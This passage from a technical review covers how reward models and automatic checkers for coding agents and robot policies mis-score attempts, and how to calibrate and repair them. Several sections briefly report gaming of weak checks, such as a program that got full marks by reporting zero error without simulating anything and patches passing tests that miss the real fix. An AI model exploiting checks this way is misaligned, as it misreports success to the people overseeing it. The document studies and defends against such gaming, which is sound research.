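
Across four benchmarks, this reduced the average gap between scores and success rates from 0.257 to 0.186. Using the scores to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. However, the penalty doesn't depend on which policy will continue. The final score can't fall below the lowest prediction, so if every prediction is near 0.85, the score can't drop to 0.30 for a policy that succeeds 30% of the time. For a stronger policy, lowering the score could make it less accurate.

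Changing the policy can also reverse which of two steps is more likely to lead to success. A weak coding agent might have a 40% chance of success after a small patch and a 10% chance after starting a rewrite, while a strong agent has chances of 60% and 90%. A score learned from the weak agent would steer the strong one towards the patch, and no uniform adjustment to the scores would fix that.

Yao and colleagues tested a reward model of this kind on newer coding agents. Developers at OpenHands, a coding-agent project, had trained it by temporal-difference learning on other agents' attempts. The reward model chose among eight unfinished attempts after 20, 40, 60 or 80 steps. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chosen attempts solved 57.8% to 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 58.6% for random choice. With Qwen 3.6 27B, they solved 63.4% to 64.6%, compared with 64.5% for random choice.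 As with SWE-RM, Yao and colleagues suspect that the reward model transfers poorly to new policies and to the software that runs them, although the test doesn't separate these causes from other weaknesses.

Their own method used checklists written for each task and stage, and solved 67.6% and 71.4% after 60 steps. The checklist scores aren't probabilities, but they were better at choosing which attempts to continue. They also depended on which model's attempts the guidance came from. On 100 of the problems, lessons drawn from Qwen's attempts improved Nemotron's results by one or two points, while lessons from Nemotron's attempts lowered Qwen's by five to seven.

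Amin and colleagues reduce the mismatch by retraining the value function after each round of robot attempts. Their data still includes human demonstrations and attempts by earlier policies, so the values reflect how those people and policies perform as well as how the latest policy does.

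## What if the pass-or-fail check is wrong?

A reward model that learns from a checker's verdicts also learns the checker's mistakes, and testing it on more of the same verdicts won't reveal them. Suppose a checker passes 500 attempts, 100 of which really failed, and fails another 500, 50 of which really succeeded. A reward model that reproduces every verdict would look perfect in accuracy, AUC and calibration, yet it would be wrong about 150 attempts. A reward model that judged every attempt correctly would disagree with the checker on those 150 and so appear only 85% accurate.

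Verifiers for coding agents have this problem because most teams, including Shum and colleagues, trained and evaluated them on test results. When Raghavendra and colleagues' checklists were stricter than the tests, the comparison with test results counted every objection as an error, even useful ones.

### Checkers in robot simulators

A simulator's pass-or-fail check can be wrong even though the simulator records the exact position of every object. Someone has to write the rule that turns those positions into a pass or a fail, and developers often test that rule only on demonstrations by a scripted expert. A trained policy may stop early or finish the task in a different way, and developers may not have tested the rule on those cases.

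Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, built an automated audit called SimAudit to look for errors there. They ran it on 142 tasks from three simulated benchmarks. The audit has four stages:

1. A language model reads the instruction and writes down what must be true for the task to be complete. Separately, it reads the checker's code and writes down what the checker accepts.
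2. From the differences, it proposes up to four situations in which the checker would give the wrong verdict.
3. It writes a short program that creates each situation in the simulator, using the robot's own movements where possible, and runs the unmodified checker.
4. A separate vision-language model, which hasn't seen the code, looks at images from several cameras and decides whether the task is really complete.

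One task is to place an object, such as a computer mouse, on a stand. The checker requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have received a command to open. It doesn't test the object's height or whether it touches the stand. The audit program made the robot pick up a mouse, lift it over the stand and send the open command. On the next simulation step, the fingers had not yet moved, so the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand. The checker reported a success, which ended the attempt.

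The language model proposed 568 situations, and the checkers gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. After the visual review removed unrealistic and mistaken cases, and the team removed repeats, 61 distinct defects remained in 49 tasks. Two people checked all 61 and agreed that each was a defect. There may be more, since the audit can find only defects that show up in the situations the language model proposes.

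| Benchmark | False successes | False failures | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | Reads the gripper command, not the gripper's actual state |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | Accepts too wide a range of positions |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | Adds a requirement that the instruction doesn't mention |

In RoboCasa365, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside the cup, so a near-miss earns full reward. In RoboDojo, a robot that places the digit 8 upside down fails, although the digit looks the same either way up.

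Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and used both versions to score the same attempts by existing policies. The largest change for a policy was on 11 RoboDojo tasks with known defects, where ten of 110 verdicts (9.1%) changed, all from fail to pass. Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, 3.1% to 5.6% of verdicts changed, mostly from pass to fail. The ranking of policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

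Some individual tasks changed far more. In one, the robot has to press a bell, but the simulator registers contact across a gap of up to 2 cm. With the repaired checker, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, and another's fell to zero. Training with the original checker would not have rewarded a policy for closing that gap.

### When a robot reports its own success

Real robots often label their own attempts with a simple automatic check. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) examined which sensors could expose a wrong label. In simulation, a scripted two-armed robot transferred a cube or inserted a peg. Bedi slightly varied the objects' position, angle and friction, so some attempts failed naturally. A rough success check used only data from the arms' joints. Bedi kept 500 attempts per task that passed this check, but 238 of the transfers and 159 of the insertions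 had actually failed.

One detector then learned to spot these false successes from joint speeds, and another from a camera image of the final scene. These are the results on attempts held back from training:

| Task | Detector | False successes caught | True successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Joint speeds | 97% | 98% |
| Transfer | Camera | 99% | 99% |
| Insertion | Joint speeds | 65% | 81% |
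| Insertion | Camera | 94% | 99% |

A failed transfer changes the load on the arm, which shows up in the joints' motion. A failed insertion shows up less clearly in that motion, so the camera helps much more with insertions than with transfers. Adding force data to the joint data made no measurable difference.

The joint results are upper bounds. Some differences in speed between successes and failures were about one part in a thousand, and the simulator had no sensor noise to hide them. The insertion result also depends on a script that used the peg's true position to adjust the arm's path.

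The camera's task was also easy, because it involved one simulated scene with objects of known colours, and the failed pegs ended up away from the socket rather than a millimetre short of it. Its 94% result therefore doesn't conflict with the near-chance results of vision-language judges on real assembly.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Software tests misjudge patches for much the same reason that robot checkers make mistakes. Developers write the tests to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible patch.

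In one SWE-bench problem, the web framework Django has to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' patch converts the password to text, but their test uses only a password that is already text. Coding agents produced 25 patches that left out the conversion. All of them passed the test, but they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the tests for SWE-bench Verified had passed some incorrect patches. It strengthened the tests and applied them to 11,041 patches that 30 leading agents had written and the original tests had passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

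An earlier project, UTBoost, strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 problems, but it also found mistakes in the software that reads the test reports. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing that software alone changed 79 verdicts on SWE-bench Verified and 64 on SWE-bench Lite, an overlapping collection. So some of the original verdicts were wrong even about whether the patch had passed its tests.

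*SWE-Proof* (2026) gives a still higher estimate. It describes a search for tests that the developers' patch passes but the patch being checked fails. The search found such tests for 26.8% of the patches that had passed every original test.

Both estimates rely on the developers' patch to define correct behaviour, but a patch that behaves differently in some unusual case isn't always wrong. According to Wu and colleagues, Wang, Pradel and Liu flagged 260 of 877 passing patches for behaving differently from the developers' versions. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51.

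### Tests that reject valid fixes

Stronger tests can also reject correct solutions. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 problems depended on details of the developers' patch, so they revised or removed those tests before rescoring the agents.

The original tests have this fault too. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as the function name get_annotation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention. One description covers only a missing answer from a SymPy function, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the developers fixed in the same change.

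OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. Some tests reject valid solutions, and others accept incomplete ones.

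VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports on a smaller audit of 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks, in which a language model judged whether each patch really worked. By its judgments, the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. The judge may have made mistakes, and Datacurve, the company behind the audit, makes a competing benchmark.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also found mostly false failures when it audited its own checkers for tasks in which agents restore or rebuild software. Of 28 defects, 24 made the checkers reject correct work and only two made them accept wrong work. This may partly reflect where developers look, since they are more likely to investigate an unexpected failure than an unexpected success. SimAudit looked for both kinds of error and found more false successes.

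### Why recurring errors differ from random noise

Suppose a checker makes its mistakes at random, with a new draw for every attempt. It passes a correct patch with probability a and a wrong one with probability f. A policy with a true success rate of p then earns an average reward of

p × a + (1 − p) × f = f + (a − f)p.

As long as a is greater than f, this average rises with p, so random errors don't change which policy is best. With Datacurve's rates, a is 0.76 and f is 0.085, so the average is 0.085 + 0.675p. Training would need more attempts because the signal is weaker, but the errors would average out.

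Errors in real tests recur on the same programs. The Django test accepts a patch without the conversion every time, so a policy that always writes that patch gets a reward of 1 while its true success rate is 0, and more attempts only reinforce the mistake. A reward model trained on these results likewise learns that patches without the conversion are correct. Random label errors would instead mostly pull its scores towards the middle, because they have no pattern for it to learn.

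*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites experiments on random and systematic errors in the check. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping up to 15% of verdicts at random did little damage to training. Egashira and colleagues found that, in arithmetic tasks, systematically passing wrong answers could stall learning or make it collapse, and that the damage depended on which errors the check made, not just how many.

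### Training on weak tests and strict ones

The errors in those experiments were artificial. Zhang tested natural errors in a preregistered comparison, meaning Zhang set the main measures and thresholds before any results came in. The comparison used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 100 extra tests per problem.

Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 of the problems. Zhang rewarded one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests alone. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 updates. Zhang then scored both with extra tests on 292 new problems.

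The version trained on the stricter tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of −0.42 to +0.74, well inside the 1.5-point margin set in advance. During training, the reward from the original tests was 8.37 points higher, so the weaker tests inflated the model's apparent performance but had no noticeable effect on its actual performance.

Of the recorded programs that the original tests rewarded, 2,821 failed the extra tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 and verified that 47.57% were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the records come from the same few problems. Many of the other programs failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs or correct answers marked as wrong. As Zhang found more of these faults, the verified share fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%.

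Programs that passed only the original tests did not become more common during training. Their share of all rewarded programs was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes instead of teaching the model to make new ones.

The way GRPO assigns advantages helps explain this. When a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that pass, both get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. But in 11.9% of the groups with any pass, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantages went to wrong programs.

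### What the null result doesn't rule out

The models in Zhang's comparison gained only about two points from training, so a loss of 0.74 points, at the edge of the interval, would be a sizeable share of that gain. Performance on particular problems may also have suffered more than the average shows. On 47 new problems where an earlier check had found weak tests, the version trained on stricter tests finished 1.60 points ahead. That result was exploratory, and a second model showed the opposite.

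All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. Zhang also ran two of them for 800 updates and again saw no growth in wrongly rewarded programs, although for one of them a moderate rise could have gone undetected. These longer runs reused the same 250 problems. These results don't show what a stronger coding agent would do if it could work out what a weak test fails to check.

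Recurring errors can do much more harm when a false success is far easier to achieve than a real one. For example, Gumbsch and colleagues' policy earned rewards just for picking up the nut and never completed the task.

### Repairing a checker

Song and colleagues first replaced indirect measurements with physical ones. The repaired checker tests whether the gripper is still exerting force on the object, where the old one read the gripper command, so it now rejects the mouse held above the stand. They then matched the conditions to the instruction. A bottle must now be moving to count as shaken, and a robot told only to pick up two bottles no longer has to hold them at the centre of the table.

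Song and colleagues also required success to last for one second. In one task, a stack of three overhanging blocks passed the original checker, which ended the attempt as a success, but the stack was falling within 60 milliseconds. Waiting also separates a policy that is about to let go of an object from one that would hold on forever, both of which the original checker accepted. In ten cases where it had accepted an object still in the gripper, the researchers let the simulation continue with the gripper opening, and the object ended up in the right place every time.

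To test whether the repaired checkers were too strict, the team ran them on 1,233 attempts by the scripted experts, and every attempt passed. The checkers could still reject a valid method that none of the scripted experts uses.

Software checkers can also rely on the wrong signal. One of Liu and colleagues' tasks was to write a fluid-flow simulator, and the checker used an error measure that the program itself reported. A 134-line program that simulated nothing got full marks by evaluating formulas from the instructions and reporting an error of zero. Liu and colleagues recommend recomputing such measures from the program's output.

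For tests, the choice of inputs matters more than their number. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. The reward was 1 for a valid input that separated the programs, 0 for a valid input that didn't and −1 for an invalid input. They then compared sets of inputs by using each set to choose among 64 programs per problem, favouring programs whose outputs agreed with the most others. On a set of olympiad problems, 16 inputs from the official tests worked much better than 64 random ones, and the trained model's inputs worked better still.

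If a problem has only one correct answer and programs give different outputs, at least one program is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. To settle this, Yu and colleagues start from the developers' patch. A language model writes altered versions of it, and three models vote on whether each version still behaves the same way. The method adds a test when a wrong version passes, and loosens the responsible test when a correct version fails. Loosening is necessary because adding tests can only increase the number of rejected patches, including valid ones.

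Agreement between candidates can also reveal a faulty check. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which included a scale factor that the instructions never defined. Models can make the same mistake, though, so agreement is a reason to inspect the check but doesn't prove it wrong.

Developers can find the weakest tests before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The results predicted which problems would produce wrongly rewarded programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs came from 18 of the 250 problems.

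## How can a score be checked against actual completion?

A developer can check a score by comparing it with trusted verdicts on a sample of attempts by the current policy. Borderline attempts need a separate check, because a score can look almost perfect on average and still be badly wrong about them.

### The procedure

Suppose a reward model gives a success probability at the end of each attempt. The check has six steps:

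1. Freeze the policy and the reward model, then collect a random sample of the policy's attempts, say 1,000. Demonstrations and attempts by older policies may have a different pass rate at the same score.
2. Record each score before anyone sees the verdict, in the form that training will use.
3. Get a trusted verdict on each attempt. Ordinary tests and simulator checks make mistakes, so this may mean measuring the peg's depth with a gauge, or having an engineer review a patch as well as running stronger tests.
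4. Sort the attempts into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot each bin's pass frequency against its average score. This plot is a reliability diagram. A calibrated score follows the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high.
5. Make the same plot for borderline attempts alone.
6. Make it again for each type of task, since scores that are too high on one task can cancel out scores that are too low on another.

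Borderline attempts include near-misses and the successes that look like them. The developer should select them by a criterion other than the verdict, such as whether a peg ends within 2 mm of full depth or a patch passes at least 90% of its tests. If the group contained only failures, its pass frequency would be zero by definition, and every score above zero would look too high.

### What the standard measures miss

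Three measures summarise the comparison. Let sᵢ be the score of attempt i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. There are N attempts, of which n_b are in bin b.

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |pass frequency in bin b − average score in bin b|

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUC = (pairs with the pass scored higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (passes × failures)

Each pair in the AUC formula consists of one pass and one failure.

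Now suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts. Of these, 450 clearly pass and score 1, and 450 clearly fail and score 0. The other 100 are borderline. They all score 0.9, but only 30 of them pass. The score is perfect for 900 attempts and too high by 0.6 for the rest, so

ECE = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × |0.3 − 0.9| = 0.06.

All three measures look good overall and poor on the borderline attempts:

| Measure | All 1,000 attempts | 100 borderline attempts |
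|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.057 | 0.57 |
| AUC | 0.996 | 0.50 |

ECE can be zero even when the borderline scores are this wrong. Suppose instead that 600 attempts are clear successes that also score 0.9, and 300 are clear failures that score 0. Including the 100 borderline attempts, 700 attempts score 0.9, and exactly 90% of them (630) pass. The clear successes score 0.1 too low, which offsets the much larger error on the borderline attempts.

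Park and colleagues point out that a constant score also has an ECE of zero if it equals the average pass rate. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) included such a constant in *VLAConf* when they compared ways of predicting whether a simulated robot would succeed. The robot's policy succeeded about 91% of the time.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
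| Linear predictor | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant has the best ECE but can't tell a success from a failure.

Small samples cause the opposite problem by making a good score look worse than it is. If 500 attempts are spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated score will have a measured ECE of about 0.045 by chance. Using fewer bins reduces this noise but lets more errors cancel out within each bin.

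The Brier score penalises a constant prediction, but it combines calibration and separation in one number, so it doesn't show which one is poor. It can also look excellent when passes are rare. If 1% of attempts pass, always predicting 0.01 gives a Brier score of about 0.01. A developer should compare the Brier score with p(1 − p), the score from always predicting the pass rate p.

AUC measures only how scores rank attempts, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Its value also depends on which failures are in the sample, and easy failures can hide poor performance on hard ones, as happened with Robometer in the wrong-drawer case. Testing how well a score picks the best attempt can't replace these measures, because two coding verifiers with nearly equal selection gains had opposite effects when used as rewards.

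### Turning a progress score into a probability

None of this works directly on a progress score, because 0.9 can be the correct progress score for a failed attempt. ECE would count that as an error of 0.9.

The developer first has to measure how often attempts with each progress score pass. For a peg task, the results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Final progress score | Attempts | Passes | Success probability |
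|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 250 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 200 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Above 0.95 | 150 | 120 | 0.80 |

A final progress score of 0.9 then becomes a success probability of 0.15. The developer should test this conversion on new attempts, because it will look more accurate than it is on the attempts it was fitted to. If the probability always rises with the progress score, the conversion keeps attempts in the same order, so it matters little for picking the best attempt but a great deal for calibration.

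For scores given during an attempt, the conversion must also account for the time remaining. A peg that is halfway down with 50 steps left may have a good chance of going all the way in, while one at the same depth with two steps left has almost none.

### Scores from balanced training data

When few attempts pass, developers often train a reward model on equal numbers of passes and failures. This makes its scores too high for the policy's real attempts. If only 10% of attempts pass, a score of 0.8 from such a model means a success probability of about 0.31.

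The reason is easiest to see with odds, the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a failure. Let x be what the reward model observes and π the policy's pass rate. By Bayes' rule,

P(pass | x) / P(fail | x) = [P(x | pass) / P(x | fail)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first bracket shows how much more common the observation is among passes than among failures. The second is the odds of a pass before anyone looks at the attempt. In balanced data, the second bracket is 1, so a score of 0.8 means that the first bracket is 0.8/0.2 = 4. For a policy that passes 10% of the time, the second bracket is 0.1/0.9, so the odds are

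4 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.44,

and the probability is 0.44/1.44 ≈ 0.31.

Counting attempts gives the same answer. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, 100 pass and 900 fail, and that the camera image looks a certain way in 40% of the passes and 10% of the failures, a ratio of four to one. Then 40 passes and 90 failures look that way, so the fraction of those attempts that pass is 40/130, or about 0.31.

If the training data had a pass rate of π₀ instead of one half, the corrected probability is

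p = s × (π/π₀) / [s × (π/π₀) + (1 − s) × (1 − π)/(1 − π₀)].

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits this adjustment to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) and shows that weighting the outcomes in the training loss can produce the same change. The extra weight in Robometer's loss can therefore distort its scores.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, trained models to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant. About 20% of the tumours were. Models trained on balanced data gave probabilities that were much too high, by 1.32 to 1.50 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). The formula predicts a shift of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Balancing also didn't improve AUC, which was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without it.

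Training a model on equal numbers of passes and failures also affects the choice of threshold. If 10% of attempts actually pass and a developer rewards every attempt that such a model scores above 0.5, the reward goes to attempts with a success probability as low as 10%.

The correction is exact only if balancing changed how many passes and failures there were, but not what they look like. Randomly discarding failures meets this condition, but SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by blending real ones, does not. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) describes a test in which the formula failed to repair a model trained with SMOTE, and ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Artificial robot failures, such as videos of successes that are cut short, probably also break the condition, because they don't look like a random sample of what the policy does wrong. A reward model trained on them needs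 a new comparison with real verdicts.

### How many attempts to check

The number of verdicts needed depends on the claim. Suppose a developer wants to show that false successes are rare among accepted attempts, meaning those that score above the threshold for a reward. If a fraction f of accepted attempts are false successes, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

With n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when f is 0.99%. So if the developer checks 300 accepted attempts and finds no false success, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3/n. For 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n, or 1.5% here. One false success among the 300 would raise the 95% limit to about 1.6%.

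The limit applies to accepted attempts as a whole. If only 10 of the 300 were borderline, finding no errors among them would still be compatible with a 26% false-success rate for borderline attempts, so a claim about near-misses needs its own sample. The limit also holds only for the policy that made the attempts.

Finding a large error takes far fewer verdicts. If 30 of 100 borderline attempts pass, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so a score of 0.9 is clearly wrong. Even 20 attempts would probably expose a gap that large.

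High scores are often rare, and a plain random sample then wastes most of its verdicts. Suppose a policy makes 10,000 attempts and only 300 score above 0.8. A random sample of 400 would contain about 12 of these. The developer could instead check 200 of the 300 high-scoring attempts and 200 of the other 9,700. To get correct averages, each checked attempt must count for all the attempts it represents:

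| Score | Attempts | Checked | Weight of each | Passes found | Estimated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 120 | 180 |
| 0.8 or below | 9,700 | 200 | 48.5 | 2 | 97 |

The estimated pass rate is 277/10,000, or 2.8%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 122/400, or 30.5%. The Brier score, ECE and AUC need the same weights. In the AUC, each pass–fail pair is weighted by the product of its two attempts' weights.

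The drawback is an imprecise estimate for low scores. Two passes in 200 could come from a true rate between about 0.1% and 3.6%, or between 12 and 350 successes that the reward model scored low. A developer worried about false failures should check more low-scoring attempts.

### Repairing the scores

If the scores are wrong in a consistent way, a developer can keep the reward model and use a curve to correct its scores. The developer needs one group of attempts with verdicts to fit the curve and another to test it.

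Platt scaling, as Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define it, replaces a score s with

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αs + β))).

The developer chooses α and β to make the observed verdicts as likely as possible. With only two numbers to fit, the method needs little data, but the curve always has the same general shape. For example, it can't convert 0 to exactly 0 and 1 to exactly 1, whereas the correction for balanced data does. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn against automatically using the method on models trained after discarding part of the larger class. They conclude that it may be appropriate if it would also have worked on a model trained on all the data.

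A simpler option is to add the same constant to every score's log-odds. The correction for balanced data makes the same kind of shift, but here the developer estimates its size from the verdicts. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by one number, is less useful here. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 and higher scores stay above it. No temperature can therefore turn a score of 0.8 into 0.3. Park and colleagues found temperature scaling inadequate for reward models that score partial solutions.

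Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Suppose four equally full bins, in order of score, have pass frequencies of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 0.1, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.8. It can fit any rising curve but needs more verdicts, because each step depends on only some of the attempts. In the SMOTE test, isotonic regression repaired the calibration when the formula could not.

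### Why recalibration can't separate identical scores

A recalibration curve uses only the old score, so two attempts with the same score always get the same new one. In the first example, the curve would lower all 100 borderline scores from 0.9 to 0.3. ECE would fall to zero, but the 70 failures would still get the same score as the 30 passes. In the second example, the clear successes also scored 0.9, and 90% of the attempts at that score passed, so the curve would leave the score unchanged.

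If the reward model's inputs differ between the two groups, retraining might separate them. If the inputs are identical, the model needs another input, such as a force reading or a second camera view.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate whether code patches written by the same model were correct. On 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches an average success probability of 73%, but only 35% passed. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. It couldn't improve how the scores ranked the patches, and their AUC was only 0.58, with a 95% interval (0.46 to 0.70) that includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. The corrected scores therefore matched the pass rate but were little help in finding the patches that worked. Some patches may also have been wrongly passed or failed because of the faults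 in this benchmark's tests.

The researchers also told the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate. With GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered scores by almost the same amount for passing patches (0.11) and failing ones (0.12). A recalibration curve could have done the same with less computation. With Claude Opus 4.5, scores fell by 0.16 for failing patches and 0.08 for passing ones, and AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

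One patch that failed shows how searching for bugs can add evidence. The patch added a new book identifier to a list of default fields so that a library catalogue would return it. A standard review gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding review found that another function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

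Developers can also build calibration into training by choosing a loss that is lowest when the model gives its true chance of being right. Such a loss is called a *proper scoring rule*. The Brier score is one. If the true chance of a pass is p and the model gives q, its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. The expected distance between q and the outcome isn't always smallest at q = p. When p = 0.6, it is 0.48 for the accurate score q = 0.6 but only 0.4 for the exaggerated score q = 1.

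Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train language models that give an answer along with their confidence in it. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the reward is

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any answer, the best confidence is therefore q = p, which leaves p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

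Not every proper scoring rule keeps this second incentive. Suppose the reward replaced the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would receive 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a confidence of 0.5 would receive 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. With RLCR's reward, the same two answers average 0 and 0.25. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

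Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model reached 63.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50, about what it would get by always expressing complete confidence. With RLCR, it reached 62.1% accuracy with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUC of 0.69. On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. On six other sets of questions, the RLCR model trained on multi-paragraph questions had an ECE of 0.21, which is still large but lower than the 0.46 from rewarding correctness alone.

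Later experiments were less successful. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that RLCR lowered the ECE of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, without improving its AUC. Before training, the model gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, so training had few chances to reward low values. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a similar failure with a 14-billion-parameter model. Over 437 training steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%, although the researchers had done little tuning.

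Wang and colleagues address this problem by teaching the model a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the answers to a question are correct, the target is 0.8 for the correct ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. This initial training improved both calibration and AUC with five reinforcement-learning methods, including RLCR. The experiments all used questions with short answers, so they don't show how well the approach works for long coding tasks.

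### How well calibrated is a robot policy's confidence?

Some robot policies produce numbers that could serve as a success probability. OpenVLA, for example, chooses each part of a movement from a fixed list and gives every option a probability. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen options before the robot's first movement and tested that average as a prediction of success. They ran 500 simulated attempts for each of 22 combinations of policy and task set.

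ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. The worst result came from OpenVLA on the set where it succeeded least often (53% of attempts). Confidence was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The NORA policy succeeded in 96% of attempts on one set but had an ECE of 0.210, so most of that error must have come from confidence that was too low.

In tests with OpenVLA, calibration improved until about halfway through an attempt and then levelled off or got worse. The policy's probabilities measure confidence in its next movement, not the chance that the task will succeed. If a robot has knocked over a wine bottle and can't pick it up again, its chance of success is near zero, but the policy may still assign a high probability to its next movement.

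Averaging confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to about 40%. In some cases, fitting a separate Platt curve to each part of the movement, such as wrist rotation or grip, gave an ECE almost 20% lower than fitting a single curve.

Confidence in movements can also fail to separate successes from failures. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) found that OpenVLA's confidence in its least certain movement component had an AUC of 0.45 on 100 simulated attempts, slightly worse than guessing. Training the policy to be more confident in successful attempts than in failed ones raised that measure's AUC to 0.73, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%. A small predictor using the original policy's internal features reached 0.64 without changing the policy's behaviour. Godwin did not test whether any of these scores were calibrated.

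Real-robot evidence is limited. Huang and colleagues' method also reads a policy's internal features, then uses Platt scaling to turn them into a success probability. They tested it on 151 real attempts. The last column below gives p(1 − p), the Brier score of always predicting the task's own success rate:

| Task | Successes | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
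| Put cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put duck in cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

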